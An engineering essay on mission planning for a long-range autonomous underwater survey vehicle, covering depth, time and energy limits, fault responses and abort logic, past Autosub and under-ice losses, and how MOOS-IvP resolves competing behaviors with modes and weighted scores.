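The standard deviation σ of the error in a sounding is 11.5 meters at a depth of 1,000 meters, so about one sounding in twenty could be wrong by more than 23 meters. That applies where a ship has taken soundings. In remote waters, chartmakers fill large gaps by interpolation, and the errors can be much bigger.

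Position error makes the chart even less useful. If the seabed slopes 1 meter in every 50 and a vehicle is 2.8 km from its estimated position, the bottom could be up to 56 meters higher or lower than expected. Together the two errors come to about 80 meters, which the staff would have to add to the clearance they wanted.

A minimum altitude avoids both errors because the vehicle measures its altitude directly. But the sonar can lose the seabed, as the Antarctic vehicle's velocity log sometimes did over steep ground or in very clear water, when it recorded a forward speed of zero. If an altitude sonar also reported zero when it lost the seabed, BHV_OpRegion would stop the vehicle as if it had hit the bottom. The newer version lets the staff set a delay to guard against false positions but not false altitudes, so they need to filter the sonar readings before the behavior uses them.

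The Naval Postgraduate School's example rule, to stay at least 20 meters deep near shipping, needs separate software. Benjamin's (2026) slides for an MIT course list a behavior for minimum and maximum depth.

### Time

The staff can ignore clock error, since even a cheap clock should be off by only a minute or so after a month. The hard part is deciding what the time limit is for. Benjamin describes it as a way to end the mission if every other safeguard fails, and adds that it can greatly reduce the search area for a vehicle that has disappeared. The survey vehicle covers 130 km a day, so each day taken off the limit brings the edge of the search area 130 km closer.

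The time limit must be longer than the slowest mission the staff would accept. A 0.3 m/s head current on the way home would lengthen the mission by about two days, to a little over 31 days, and the battery would run out after about 42 days. A limit of 35 days falls between the two, and the staff would enter it as 3,024,000 seconds. The clock starts when the autonomy software first takes control, which may be some time before the vehicle dives.

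Setting a time parameter to zero could remove a safeguard or end the mission, depending on the behavior. In MOOS-IvP's newer operating-region behavior, a maximum time of zero means no limit, whereas in the 2013 version of its constant-depth behavior, a duration of zero makes the behavior finish immediately.

### Energy

The energy limit tells the vehicle when to stop surveying and go home. It has to cover the return trip and a reserve:

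threshold = P × d / (v − c) + R

In the calculation for the cable survey, P is the power the vehicle draws, d is the distance home, v is its speed through the water, c is the current against it and R is the reserve.

| Item | Energy |
|---|---|
| Full battery | 1,500 kWh |
| Trip out, 1,000 km at 1.5 m/s | 278 kWh |
| 14 days on site | 504 kWh |
| Left at the end of the survey | 718 kWh |
| Return against a 0.3 m/s current | 347 kWh |
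| Reserve, 20% of the battery | 300 kWh |
| Turn-back threshold | 647 kWh |
| Margin | 71 kWh |

The vehicle uses 36 kWh a day, so the margin is worth about two days on site.

That margin depends heavily on the current. In a 0.5 m/s current, the return would take 417 kWh instead of 347, which would raise the threshold to 717 kWh and eliminate the margin. If the current is uncertain by 0.2 m/s, the staff can't promise the commander any spare days.

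The threshold, like the tight limit on navigation error, should apply only to the two survey goals. If it also applied to the return, it would end the return immediately.

Measuring the energy left is harder than measuring depth or time. Many lithium batteries hold a fairly steady voltage until they are nearly empty, so the vehicle usually has to subtract the energy it has used from what the battery held at launch. If cold water or age has cut the real capacity by 5%, the battery holds 75 kWh less than the vehicle calculates. The vehicle would turn back with 572 kWh rather than 647, but the reserve would cover the shortfall and it would get home with 225 kWh left.

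The power figure may be too low. *Autosub Long Range ALR-1500* (2020), a specification sheet from the National Oceanography Centre, gives a range of 5,500 km at 0.6 m/s with instruments that draw 4.5 watts. *Autosub Long Range 1500* (Phillips, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a continuous 2,000 km trial at sea that took five weeks, at an average of about 0.66 m/s, and used half of the installed energy. This implies a total range of about 4,000 km. Differences in instruments, speed and sea conditions may explain the gap, but most real missions will also differ from the specification in these ways.

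If the survey vehicle fell short by as much, it would draw about 2.1 kW instead of 1.5. The trip out, the full survey and the return would then need 1,552 kWh, more than the battery holds. With the threshold, the vehicle would turn back after about nine and a half days on site and reach home with 170 kWh left. The commander would lose a third of the survey but recover the vehicle and its data.

Maneuvering also increases energy use. Ocean Science & Technology's *Cellula Envoy AUV surpasses 2000 km submerged using hydrogen fuel cells* reports that on a submerged run of 2,023 km, the vehicle made more than 4,000 turns and other maneuvers, each using more energy than steady travel. The claim comes from the maker, but it gives the staff enough reason to measure power use on survey lines before they rely on a figure from a straight run.

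### When limits conflict

Some limits conflict with each other, and the staff can find these conflicts before launch. A vehicle that must stay 20 meters below the surface and 50 meters above the seabed can't cross water 60 meters deep. It has to go around, and if the detour adds 50 km to the trip home, the turn-back threshold rises by 17 kWh. A wider buffer around forbidden waters can also lengthen the route.

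Other conflicts depend on what happens at sea. For example, the vehicle may need to surface for a position fix near ships, where its orders forbid surfacing. MOOS-IvP's periodic-surfacing behavior counts down a set period, brings the vehicle up, and waits for an event such as a GPS fix. If another condition forbids surfacing when the countdown ends, the behavior enters a state called "ascending blocked" and leaves the vehicle submerged.

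That resolves the conflict by keeping the vehicle submerged, but its position error keeps growing. The behavior limits how long the vehicle waits at the surface, with 600 seconds used in an example from a Benjamin (2024) lecture, but it does not limit how long the behavior can stay blocked. If the wait at the surface times out, the vehicle can dive again without a fix.

The staff therefore need to rank the limits. For the cable survey, a reasonable order would be:

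1. Limits that protect other people or keep the vehicle out of forbidden waters.
2. Limits that keep the vehicle from being lost, such as its maximum depth, minimum altitude and turn-back threshold.
3. Limits that protect the quality of the map, such as the maximum position error.
4. The schedule.

The commander should approve the order of priority, because it depends on the mission. A navy that fears losing secret equipment might rank recovering the vehicle above everything else.

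BHV_OpRegion doesn't supply such a ranking. The newer version checks time first, then depth, altitude and area, but any breach leads to the same all-stop. The order only determines which breach the behavior reports if the vehicle breaks two limits at once.

Part of the ranking may also need to change during the mission. Xu and colleagues combine mission progress, uncertainty and physical demands such as energy use in one weighted total, whose weights vary with the mission phase and remaining resources. Uncertainty may matter most in unknown terrain, and energy during long monitoring. Their formula is only a sketch, and a weighted total suits preferences better than hard limits, since a large enough gain in mapping could outweigh a trip into forbidden waters. But the idea of changing priorities by phase applies to the survey. On arrival, a fix is worth the roughly 2 kWh it takes to surface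 and dive again, because a position error at that point affects every line that follows. On the way home, with no lines left to map, the vehicle can usually skip the fix to save energy, as long as its route stays well clear of forbidden waters.

A ranking still needs numbers. If ships keep the vehicle from surfacing for a fix past its third day, its drift grows by 0.13 km a day, and the buffer around the forbidden waters has to grow by the same amount. The staff could load the buffer as a formula, 0.5 km for the dive plus 0.1% of the distance traveled since the last fix, and have a separate program update the boundary as the vehicle moves. The vehicle would then skip about two survey lines near the forbidden waters for every three days it could not surface, and could map the rest.

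## Choosing what the vehicle does when something goes wrong

A vehicle can stay within every limit in its orders and still run into problems, such as a failed sensor or frozen software. The staff have to decide before launch whether it will then take one of the default actions or continue with a smaller task. Each response depends on some part of the vehicle still working.

### What each response assumes

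Surfacing is the obvious choice in open water, because the vehicle can get a GPS fix and radio its position. The National Oceanography Centre's Autosub vehicles drop a weight to float up in an emergency. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, consider this feasible away from coasts and shipping, though wind, waves and fog add to the risk. Under an ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet, the vehicle would hit ice that is typically 180 meters thick even at its seaward edge. Griffiths and Trembanis put the chance of recovering a vehicle stranded there at almost zero.

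Sea ice is sometimes thin enough for a ship to break through. When Puma, a vehicle from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), came up among Arctic sea ice, engineers steered it toward their icebreaker with acoustic commands. As WHOI's *At the Mercy of the Ice* recounts, a helicopter crew then listened for its beacon with a receiver designed to find avalanche victims. The recovery took hours, even with a ship, a helicopter and the engineers on the scene.

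Surfacing is also possible only if the vehicle can still float. On one trial, a faulty altimeter let Autosub2 plough through soft mud until it stopped. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *Muddy Nose*, the mud in its nose made the vehicle too heavy to rise even after it dropped its weight. The equipment needed for surfacing must also survive the fault. WHOI's vehicle ABE disappeared off Chile. According to Marine Link, if one of its spheres had imploded at 3,000 meters, the others would have followed, destroying the systems that communicated with the ship and brought the vehicle up.

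Stopping works well on the seabed if the hull can withstand the pressure there. In mid-water, a current of 0.3 m/s would carry a stopped vehicle 26 km a day.

Waiting is useful only if somebody can contact the vehicle. In 1996 Theseus, a Canadian vehicle that laid fiber optic cable under Arctic ice, failed to home on an acoustic beacon near the end of a 350 km round trip. King's *AUVs Under Ice* describes how it parked under the ice until its operators ordered it back to the launch hole. The cable survey vehicle would have no operators within acoustic range to send such an order.

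A vehicle needs propulsion, energy and a sound position estimate to return to base. In the Celtic Sea, a faulty navigation sensor sent Autosub3 the wrong way. It hit the seabed and was caught in a discarded fishing net for weeks, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3*. An order to go home would not have helped if the vehicle had relied on the same sensor. The choice of route also matters. Theseus's builder, International Submarine Engineering, claims in Marine Technology News' *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)* that its vehicles can work out the safest abort route from set parameters.

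Carrying on with a smaller task assumes that the fault won't get worse. In the summer of 2006, Autosub3's propeller slowed on three successive missions, and after the second, engineers found damaged insulation in the motor. The three missions covered 489 km in total, and the cable survey vehicle would have to travel twice that distance with a failing motor just to get home.

### When to trigger it

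A vehicle needs to respond to some triggers at once. A vehicle log from MBARI (2025), a marine research institute in California, records four water alarms from the bow in less than a second. The software then activated a burn wire, which releases a weight. The event may have been a test, but a real leak would justify responding that quickly, because more water enters while the vehicle waits for more evidence.

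Other component failures show up only as missing data. In July 2005 Autosub3 aborted to the surface because its internal network had failed, and tests much later found badly crimped joints in the wiring. On a later mission it aborted after the unit that releases the weight had received nothing from the depth controller for 403 seconds. A trigger based on stale data can't distinguish a loose wire from a flooded compartment, and it misses a sensor that keeps sending wrong readings.

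Time limits catch faults in which nothing has visibly broken. In 1999 a software bug left Autosub1 circling in a small oval, at the correct depth, seven hours after launch. Griffiths and Trembanis give one expert's estimates of how likely this fault is to lose the vehicle:

| Place | Estimated chance of loss |
|---|---|
| Open water | 0.1% |
| Coastal water | 0.3% |
| Under sea ice | 10% |
| Under an ice shelf | 70% |

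A limit on each leg of the route would detect the circling, but the vehicle would still need a response that the bug hadn't disabled. The limit also has to work. In May 2006 Autosub3 wrongly entered homing mode and headed north. It should have left that mode after two minutes, but a configuration error would have kept it on its last heading indefinitely. The crew caught up with it by ship and stopped it with an acoustic command.

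The staff also have to decide what the vehicle does when a time limit runs out. *Formal Methods for Automated Diagnosis of Autosub 6000*, by Ernits, Dearden and Pebody, includes a sample step from one of that vehicle's mission scripts. The step begins when the vehicle reaches its last position or when the previous step's time runs out. Either way, the vehicle sets its motor to 320 watts, steers for a new position and dives to 2,000 meters. The script treats a late vehicle like one that arrived on time, whereas the Naval Postgraduate School's graphs would have a separate arrow for failure.

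A missed position fix usually calls for a slower response, because the vehicle's position estimate gets worse gradually. After water got into Autosub3's GPS antenna, the vehicle finished its next mission about 740 meters from where its operators expected it. An error that size would matter near forbidden waters, but it isn't a reason to end a month-long survey.

How sensitive a trigger should be depends on how dangerous the response is. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *a* the chance of losing the vehicle by ignoring a real fault, and *b* the chance of losing it through the default action. If only the vehicle's survival counts, and ignoring a false alarm costs nothing, the vehicle should abort when

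p × a > b

The same sensor reading can require different responses on different parts of one route. Suppose that ignoring a real fault loses the vehicle half the time. If surfacing in open water loses it 1% of the time, the vehicle should surface whenever the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being real. Under an ice shelf, surfacing is almost certain to lose the vehicle, so it should not surface there for any alarm. If turning back under the ice loses it 10% of the time, it should turn back once the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 20%.

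### Keeping the mission alive

A contingency branch can save a mission that an abort would end. Pebody (2008) reports in *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* that on 22 August 2004, Autosub2 was returning from a 144 km mission under Arctic sea ice when it met a deep ridge of ice that had drifted across its route. It got around the ridge on its third attempt. If it had aborted to the surface at the first obstacle, it would have come up under the ice.

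Each branch needs its own limit, such as a number of attempts or an amount of energy, and an action to take when it reaches that limit. Otherwise the vehicle could keep trying until its battery is flat. Autosub 6000's operators can load up to two alternative endings with each script and choose which events trigger them. One ending could handle the loss of the mapping sonar and the other a shortage of energy, for example, but any other fault would have to share those two endings.

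### Safeguards in MOOS-IvP

The basic safeguard in MOOS-IvP is the all-stop, which typically orders zero speed and zero depth. On a vehicle that floats when its propeller stops, this means surfacing. Benjamin and colleagues list four causes:

- A person has taken manual control.
- A behavior has reported an error, for example because it can't determine the vehicle's position.
- No behavior is active.
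- The active behaviors have left a required value, such as depth, unset.

The last two can result from a gap in the orders. For example, the survey behavior might end when its time runs out, while the return behavior starts only after a message that the survey is complete. If no program sends that message, no behavior is active, and the vehicle stops 1,000 km from home even though its equipment still works.

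By default, the autonomy software stays in control after an all-stop and can resume when the cause clears. The staff can instead set it to park, after which another program or a person has to release it. Parking makes sense near a support ship, but on the cable survey a few seconds of missing data could strand the vehicle. Rebooting the computer can also strand it, because the software normally starts parked. A setting can make the software start in control, though Benjamin and colleagues advise caution with it.

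Each behavior can also have a limit on stale data. The staff might require position data no more than 5 seconds old, and if no program has written a new value in that time, the behavior reports an error and causes an all-stop. Benjamin and colleagues add that the software then gives up control to a human operator, which doesn't quite match their general account of the all-stop. The staff should test what their version does, since nobody will be there to take over. The limit only checks when a value was last written, so a program that keeps publishing the same frozen position would pass. Dead reckoning that has gone three weeks without a GPS fix would also pass, so the staff need a separate check for missed fixes.

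A duration limit on a behavior is more flexible than the operating-region behavior's overall time limit, which leads only to an all-stop. When a duration limit expires, the behavior ends and can publish a message that starts another behavior, such as the return to base.

The manual is inconsistent about when the clock starts. According to one passage, it starts when the behavior first meets its conditions for running; according to another, it starts when the software first takes control. In the second case, a 14-day limit on the survey behavior would start at launch and expire after only 6.3 days on site. The staff should use the optional setting that stops the clock while the behavior is idle.

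### The standby helm

None of these safeguards works if the helm, the program that runs the behaviors, fails. MOOS-IvP therefore allows a second copy of the helm with its own, simpler mission. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of a vehicle under ice, which can't simply stop and surface, so it should try to reach a safe place for recovery.

The main helm publishes a heartbeat message each time it makes a decision, often four times a second. The standby takes over permanently if it receives no heartbeat for a number of seconds that the staff choose. The suggested minimum is two seconds, because a healthy helm can fall behind when other programs are using the processor or when a behavior is recalculating a long path. Because the takeover is permanent, a slow calculation could end the survey if the wait is too short.

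If the main helm has crashed, the handover is simple. A helm that has only hung can start working again, as in this example with invented times:

1. The main helm gets stuck in a calculation while the vehicle is following a survey line heading east.
2. Two seconds later, the standby helm takes over and orders a course west, toward home.
3. Half a minute later, the main helm finishes its calculation and publishes the result, an order to head east.
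4. On its next cycle, the main helm detects the standby's heartbeat. It publishes an all-stop, marks itself disabled and makes no more decisions.
5. The standby helm goes on ordering the vehicle west.

The vehicle receives one obsolete order and then an order to stop, and the standby soon overrides both. The stop order is there in case the standby has already halted the vehicle, because the obsolete order could otherwise set it moving again. Benjamin and colleagues assume that one odd command won't damage anything, which is reasonable for a large vehicle that takes seconds to turn. The staff should still check that the manufacturer's computer won't drop the emergency weight in response to a single zero-speed order. Benjamin and colleagues had never seen a helm crash or hang in a field exercise, so they based their design on reasoning about the failure rather than on experience.

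The standby's own mission can cause more serious trouble because the standby doesn't run its behaviors while it waits. It therefore keeps no record of which waypoints the vehicle has passed, and it starts its route from the first one. If the staff gave it the whole route home, beginning at the survey area, and the main helm failed on the way back, 200 km from base, the vehicle would turn around and travel 800 km to the first waypoint before starting for home again. By the figures used earlier, with no current, its battery would run out about 15 km short of base. Giving the standby a single waypoint at the base would avoid this, if the direct path to base stayed clear of forbidden waters from everywhere on the route.

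### Finding out what has failed

A vehicle could choose its response better if it could identify the fault. Suppose its depth sensor shows it climbing when its orders are to hold its depth. A jammed stern plane (the horizontal fin that controls pitch), a dead motor or a bad sensor could produce that reading, and each calls for a different response.

Ernits and colleagues set out to build this kind of diagnosis for Autosub 6000, which can dive to 6,000 meters. Its predecessors had made more than 400 scientific missions. During those missions, the operators permanently lost one vehicle and twice needed a remotely operated vehicle for an expensive recovery. The project concentrated on faults that could drive the vehicle into the seabed, one of the main causes of loss.

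They used Livingstone 2, a NASA diagnosis program whose predecessor flew on a spacecraft as part of the Remote Agent software. It models each component as a set of normal and faulty modes, describing how the component behaves in each mode and which other modes it can change to. When the vehicle's readings conflict with the model, the program looks for faults that would explain them. In the climbing example, normal motor current and a stern plane that doesn't move on command would point to a fault in the plane.

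The diagnosis model has to include what the vehicle is supposed to be doing, because a descent past 1,500 meters may be part of the plan on one mission and a serious fault on the next. Earlier users had run Livingstone 2 on space missions, where the configuration changed much less often. For every Autosub 6000 mission, the team may swap sensors, change the depth and abort settings, and write a new script. They often do this at sea, without the time or expertise to rebuild the model by hand.

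Ernits and colleagues proposed generating the mission part of the model from the script. Each step becomes two states, one in which the vehicle waits for an event and one in which it issues commands. The program can then follow the mission and detect a command that the vehicle failed to send.

Reading the script also allows simple checks before launch, such as confirming that the vehicle's maximum safe depth is less than the depth at which it drops its emergency weight. Otherwise, a permitted dive could trigger an abort. Earlier configuration files contained errors, and Autosub3's fault list includes an abort for excessive depth that occurred because nobody had commanded a depth mode.

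Their paper is a progress report, so it offers no evidence that the diagnosis worked at sea. The generated model also needs to be verified, and they hoped to prove that it would raise no false alarms, which they called a research challenge. They mention two researchers who argued that the risks and costs of this kind of diagnosis outweigh its benefits. They accept that this may be true for space missions but think Autosub would benefit more. Past losses give that view some support, but a wrong diagnosis could also trigger the wrong response in a healthy vehicle.

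### Losses under ice

By 2007 operators had sent only two vehicles under ice shelves, according to Griffiths and Trembanis, and had lost both, one on its first such mission and the other on its second. The latter, Autosub2, was lost on 16 February 2005 beneath 250 meters of ice, about 15 km inside the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica. King reports that the team heard its emergency beacon, which indicated an abort. The beacon gave them the vehicle's precise location, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*, but they could not reach it. In open water, a ship could probably have used that signal to find it.

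The official inquiry couldn't examine Autosub2, so it estimated how likely each explanation for the loss was (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). It considered an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. If the power failed, no default action could have brought the vehicle home. If the vehicle aborted on command, turning back might have saved it, provided the underlying fault had left it able to steer.

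Better abort logic could therefore have helped in only about half of the cases the inquiry considered likely. The inquiry estimated a 52% probability that the fault came from manufacturing or assembly, 25% that it came from maintenance, and 14% that it came from design. It expected the greatest gains from more careful manufacture and assembly, especially of electrical connectors and wiring.

Its successor, Autosub3, went under Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier in January 2009. For *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008) had asked ten experts to judge 63 faults from the vehicle's history. The researchers used the answers to estimate a 10% to 23% chance of loss, depending on the number of missions and the sea ice in front of the glacier. These estimates assumed that every mission would start with 28 to 48 km of travel in water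 where the crew could still recover the vehicle.

The team did something similar. According to *Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Exploration of the Ocean Cavity*, each run began with five hours in open water, when the crew could monitor the vehicle and send an abort signal. At its average speed under the ice, the vehicle would cover about 27 km in that time. Autosub3 covered 510 km under the ice in 94 hours and came back. One successful campaign doesn't show whether the risk was nearer 10% or 23%, and a five-hour trial can miss faults such as the bug that sent Autosub1 in circles, which took at least seven hours to appear.

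The University of Gothenburg lost its vehicle Ran under Thwaites Glacier in January 2024 (The Maritime Executive, *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf*, 2024). Ran followed a programmed route and had already made several successful dives there. On the last planned dive, it didn't appear at the programmed rendezvous point. Searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones failed to find it (*Underwater Droid AUV "Ran" Has Gone Missing Under An Antarctic Glacier*). Whatever Ran's abort logic did, it didn't bring the vehicle to open water or lead the searchers to it.

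### Fallbacks for the cable survey

The survey vehicle works under open sky, so surfacing is available to it in most places. The staff would have to exclude shipping lanes and the water under the fishing nets. They might write these fallbacks, with invented thresholds:

| Problem | Trigger | Contingency branch | Default action after an abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets block a survey line | Line unfinished after twice the planned time | Skip the line and try again in the second week | None needed |
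| Mapping sonar stops | No new data for 10 minutes | Restart it up to three times | Surface, report and return |
| No position fix | No GPS fix after 10 minutes at the surface | Widen the buffer and try again the next day | Return after three failed days |
| Velocity log fails | No valid speed for an hour near the seabed | None | Return, surfacing every 12 hours for a fix |
| Leak | Water in the hull | None | Surface and radio for help |
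| Main helm fails | No heartbeat for 10 seconds | None | Standby helm returns to base |

If the vehicle loses its velocity log, it could surface twice a day for GPS fixes. Doing so for 7.7 days would use about 30 kWh, which the reserve can cover. In a 0.3 m/s current, the vehicle could drift about 13 km between fixes, so the staff would have to route it well clear of forbidden waters. They couldn't use this fallback if the GPS had failed too.

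A leaking vehicle still has to be rescued after it surfaces. A ship traveling at 10 knots would take a little over two days to cover the 1,000 km, and in that time the same current could carry the vehicle 58 km. The vehicle would have to keep transmitting its position, so its radio and beacon need a power supply that works even if the hull floods.

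## Reconciling competing behaviors in MOOS-IvP

On most days of the cable survey nothing breaks and the vehicle doesn't need its fallbacks, but it still has to settle conflicts between behaviors that are working properly. If a fishing net hangs across a survey line that runs due east, for example, the line-following behavior favors a heading of 090 while the net-avoidance behavior favors turning away. MOOS-IvP resolves the conflict arithmetically, using some numbers that the staff choose before launch.

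### The database and the helm's loop

MOOS-IvP has two parts, MOOS and the IvP Helm. MOOS (Mission Oriented Operating Suite) comes from the University of Oxford and carries data between the programs on the payload computer. The helm, one of those programs, uses interval programming (IvP) to decide where the vehicle goes next.

Programs in MOOS exchange data only through a central database. Each one publishes named values, such as NAV_SPEED = 2.2, and subscribes to the names it needs. The staff can therefore install a better sonar program without changing the helm, as long as the new program publishes under the same names. Benjamin and colleagues concede that a central database can become a bottleneck, but they accept this because a program that hangs can't directly disturb the others. The helm would still receive no data if the database itself failed.

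The helm typically repeats the same five steps one to four times a second:

1. It reads new values from the database into its own buffer, so that every behavior works from the same information.
2. It works out which mode the mission is in.
3. It checks each behavior's conditions. The behaviors that apply score the possible actions, and may also produce messages.
4. A solver combines the scores and picks one action.
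5. The helm publishes that action, as a desired heading, speed and depth, along with the messages.

*Intro to the IvP Helm and Behaviors* (Benjamin, 2026) teaches the same five steps as the 2013 manual. At four cycles a second, the survey vehicle travels less than 40 cm between decisions. The calculation doesn't need a powerful computer. In *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025), robot boats ran the solver four times a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. However, boats choose only a heading and a speed, while an underwater vehicle must also choose a depth.

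### How the orders carry a plan

The staff write the mission in a plain-text behavior file. The file holds starting values for variables, a block of settings for each behavior, and optional mode declarations. Writing a new behavior takes a programmer, but a mission specialist can edit this file.

In the settings, the staff make many small decisions about what counts as good enough. Benjamin (2026), in *A Deeper Dive Into Behaviors*, points out that a vehicle can't hit a waypoint exactly, so the staff set a capture radius within which the waypoint counts as reached. His example uses 10 meters. A vehicle that barely misses may loop back in a very tight turn, and a wider "slip radius" prevents this by accepting a near miss. On the cable survey, the path between waypoints matters as much as the waypoints, because a current that pushes the vehicle sideways leaves a gap in the map. The staff can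 have the behavior steer toward a point a short distance ahead on the line between waypoints, which brings the vehicle back to the line sooner.

Each behavior can also have run conditions, which are tests on values in the database. A behavior is idle if it fails any of these conditions, running if it meets them all, and active once it also produces scores. The net-avoidance behavior, for example, could run for the whole survey but become active only near a net. A behavior that has finished its task is complete.

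Behaviors influence each other through flags, values that the helm publishes when a behavior changes state. In the course's first example, the Alpha mission, one behavior surveys a few waypoints while RETURN is false. When it completes, its end flag sets RETURN to true, which meets the condition of a second behavior that brings the vehicle back. The order of the steps follows from these conditions and flags rather than from a list in the file.

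The 2013 manual lists five types of flag. The 2026 slides have a sixth, which the helm publishes on every cycle while a behavior is running.

With more than a few behaviors, the conditions become hard to follow. Modes help by giving each combination of conditions a name. They form a tree, and the helm works out the current mode again on every cycle. The cable survey, without its radio report, might declare these:

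```
set MODE = ACTIVE {
  DEPLOY = true
} INACTIVE

set MODE = RETURNING {
  MODE = ACTIVE
  RETURN = true
}

set MODE = TRANSITING {
  MODE = ACTIVE
  ARRIVED != true
}

set MODE = CORRIDOR {
  MODE = ACTIVE
  CORRIDOR_DONE != true
} REST
```

The name after a closing brace applies when the conditions inside the braces fail, and the symbol != means "is not". The behaviors then need only one condition each:

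| Behavior | Runs in mode | End flag |
|---|---|---|
| Travel to the area | TRANSITING | ARRIVED = true |
| Survey the corridor | CORRIDOR | CORRIDOR_DONE = true |
| Survey the rest | REST | RETURN = true |
| Travel home | RETURNING | DEPLOY = false |
| Keep clear of nets | ACTIVE | None |

The last behavior belongs to ACTIVE, so it runs in all four modes beneath ACTIVE. A separate program could set RETURN to true when the battery reaches the turn-back threshold, and the vehicle would start for home from whichever mode it was in. That program should never set RETURN back to false, because a battery estimate that wavered around the threshold could then send the vehicle back and forth.

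The four variables have 16 possible combinations of true and false, so a person can check which mode each one produces. The sequence of modes is harder to check. In the Naval Postgraduate School's graphs, the vehicle leaves a goal only when the goal ends, and can never return to it. Here it can enter and leave modes any number of times, in an order nobody knows at launch. This makes the second attempt at the blocked corridor easy to write, since a program can set CORRIDOR_DONE to true when the vehicle meets the nets and back to false a week later. But nobody can step through every possible run, as one person could with the 69 runs of the earlier graph.

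A few details of the format could ruin the survey:

- **The order of the declarations.** If the CORRIDOR block came before the RETURNING block, the mode would always be CORRIDOR or REST by the time the helm reached RETURNING. The vehicle would never start for home, whatever its battery level.
- **Text that doesn't match.** MOOS has no true-or-false type, so it compares text. If a program writes "False", the condition RETURN = false fails. Benjamin and colleagues therefore recommend RETURN != true in the 2013 manual, although the 2026 slides still use the older form in the Alpha mission.
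- **Variables that nobody has set.** Benjamin warns that a condition with != also fails if no program has ever written to the variable. Suppose the survey runs only while NET_AHEAD != true, and the sonar program first writes to NET_AHEAD when it detects a net. The survey couldn't start until the vehicle had met a net and passed it. A starting value in the file prevents this.
- **Behaviors that have completed.** By default, a completed behavior never runs again. If the corridor behavior has a time limit and it expires in the first week, there is nothing left to run in the second unless the staff have marked the behavior as perpetual.

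Capitalization also matters, because MOOS treats `RETURN` and `return` as different variables. One of the 2026 slides shows a survey behavior that runs while `RETURN` is false, but its end flag sets `return` to true. The mistake is harmless on the slide, which covers another topic, but in the cable survey it would keep the trip home from ever starting.

### Scoring every possible action

When several behaviors are active, each one gives the solver an objective function, a score for every combination of heading, speed and depth. Each function also has a weight, which is 100 unless the staff change it. The solver picks the action with the highest weighted total:

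chosen action = the (heading, speed, depth) that maximizes w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Here f is a behavior's score for the action, w is that behavior's weight, and k is the number of active behaviors. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (2024) gives the same rule for robot boats, which choose only speed and heading.

Behaviors score combinations of heading, speed and depth, so they can rate the same heading differently at different speeds. Continuing toward a ship's path at full speed may be dangerous, while the same heading at half speed lets the ship pass ahead. A behavior that concerns only depth can ignore heading and speed.

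The number of combinations grows quickly. One example in the manual has 21 speeds and 360 headings, or 7,560 possible actions. Adding depths down to 1,400 meters in 10-meter steps would bring the total to more than a million, and the solver has little time for each decision.

The helm therefore works with simplified, piecewise linear functions. A behavior divides the possible actions into blocks and scores the actions in each block with a linear formula. Between headings of 060 and 090, for example, the score might be 70 plus one point for every degree past 060. Smaller blocks follow the original function more closely but take longer to build and solve, so a behavior can save time by using them only where the scores change in a complicated way. The manual approximates one smooth function over 251,001 points with 7,056 equal blocks, and then again with 225 blocks concentrated where the fit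 was poor.

The solver looks for the best combination of blocks, one from each behavior, and discards groups of combinations that can't contain the best action. It starts from the action it chose on the previous cycle, which roughly doubles the solver's speed. It always finds the highest total for the simplified functions, but if a behavior's blocks are too coarse to show a narrow obstacle, the solver's choice won't account for that obstacle.

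### Three headings and two behaviors

In the earlier example of the survey vehicle and the net, suppose speed and depth are fixed. The survey behavior scores a heading of 090 highest because that heading follows the survey line. The keep-away behavior scores 090 at zero because it leads straight into the net, and scores 000 highest.

| Heading | Survey score | Keep-away score | Total, equal weights | Total, keep-away weighted 3 to 1 | Total, survey weighted 3 to 1 |
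|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 090 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | **300** |
| 060 | 70 | 60 | **130** | 250 | 270 |
| 000 | 20 | 100 | 120 | **320** | 160 |

With equal weights, the vehicle turns 30 degrees and passes the net at an angle, a sensible compromise. If keep-away has three times the weight, the vehicle turns north and abandons the survey line. If the survey has three times the weight, the vehicle swims straight at the net, even though the solver has worked correctly in all three cases.

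With the survey's weight at 100, the vehicle chooses 060 as long as keep-away's weight is between 50 and 125. Below 50 it heads for the net, and above 125 it goes north. If the scores vary linearly between these headings, the choice jumps from one heading to another as the weight changes, and at exactly 50 every heading from 060 to 090 has the same total. Benjamin and colleagues say that nobody can predict which of several tied actions the solver will return, though starting the solver from the previous action makes the choice somewhat steadier.

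Adding a behavior can change the result even if nobody touches the existing weights. Suppose the staff add an energy-saving behavior, also with a weight of 100, and the current favors going east. The new behavior scores heading 090 at 100, 060 at 60 and 000 at 10. The totals become 200 for 090, 190 for 060 and 130 for 000, and the vehicle heads for the net. Whoever added the behavior may never have looked at the keep-away settings.

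The number of behaviors can also change at sea. Benjamin describes an obstacle-avoidance behavior that the helm creates under way, using a separate program's list of known obstacles. The staff need this for fishing nets, which they can't list before launch. But if two nets produce two keep-away behaviors with the scores above, the totals become 100, 190 and 220, and the vehicle goes north instead of taking 060. So the staff have to test their weights with several obstacles as well as one.

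A behavior can also set its own weight based on the vehicle's surroundings. The keep-away weight might rise steadily from 0 at 1,000 meters from the net to 300 at 200 meters. If the scores stayed the same, the vehicle would hold 090 until it was about 870 meters away, turn to 060, and turn north if it came within about 670 meters. This strengthens avoidance near the net, where it matters more, but other behaviors could together outweigh even a weight of 300.

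### Subsumption and vector summation

Behavior-based robotics predates this method and is usually traced to Rodney Brooks's 1986 subsumption architecture, which ranks behaviors and lets the highest-ranked one override the others. In the example, ranking keep-away first always sends the vehicle north while that behavior is active, and ranking the survey first always sends it into the net. Neither ranking produces a heading of 060, because the lower-ranked behavior's preferences are ignored.

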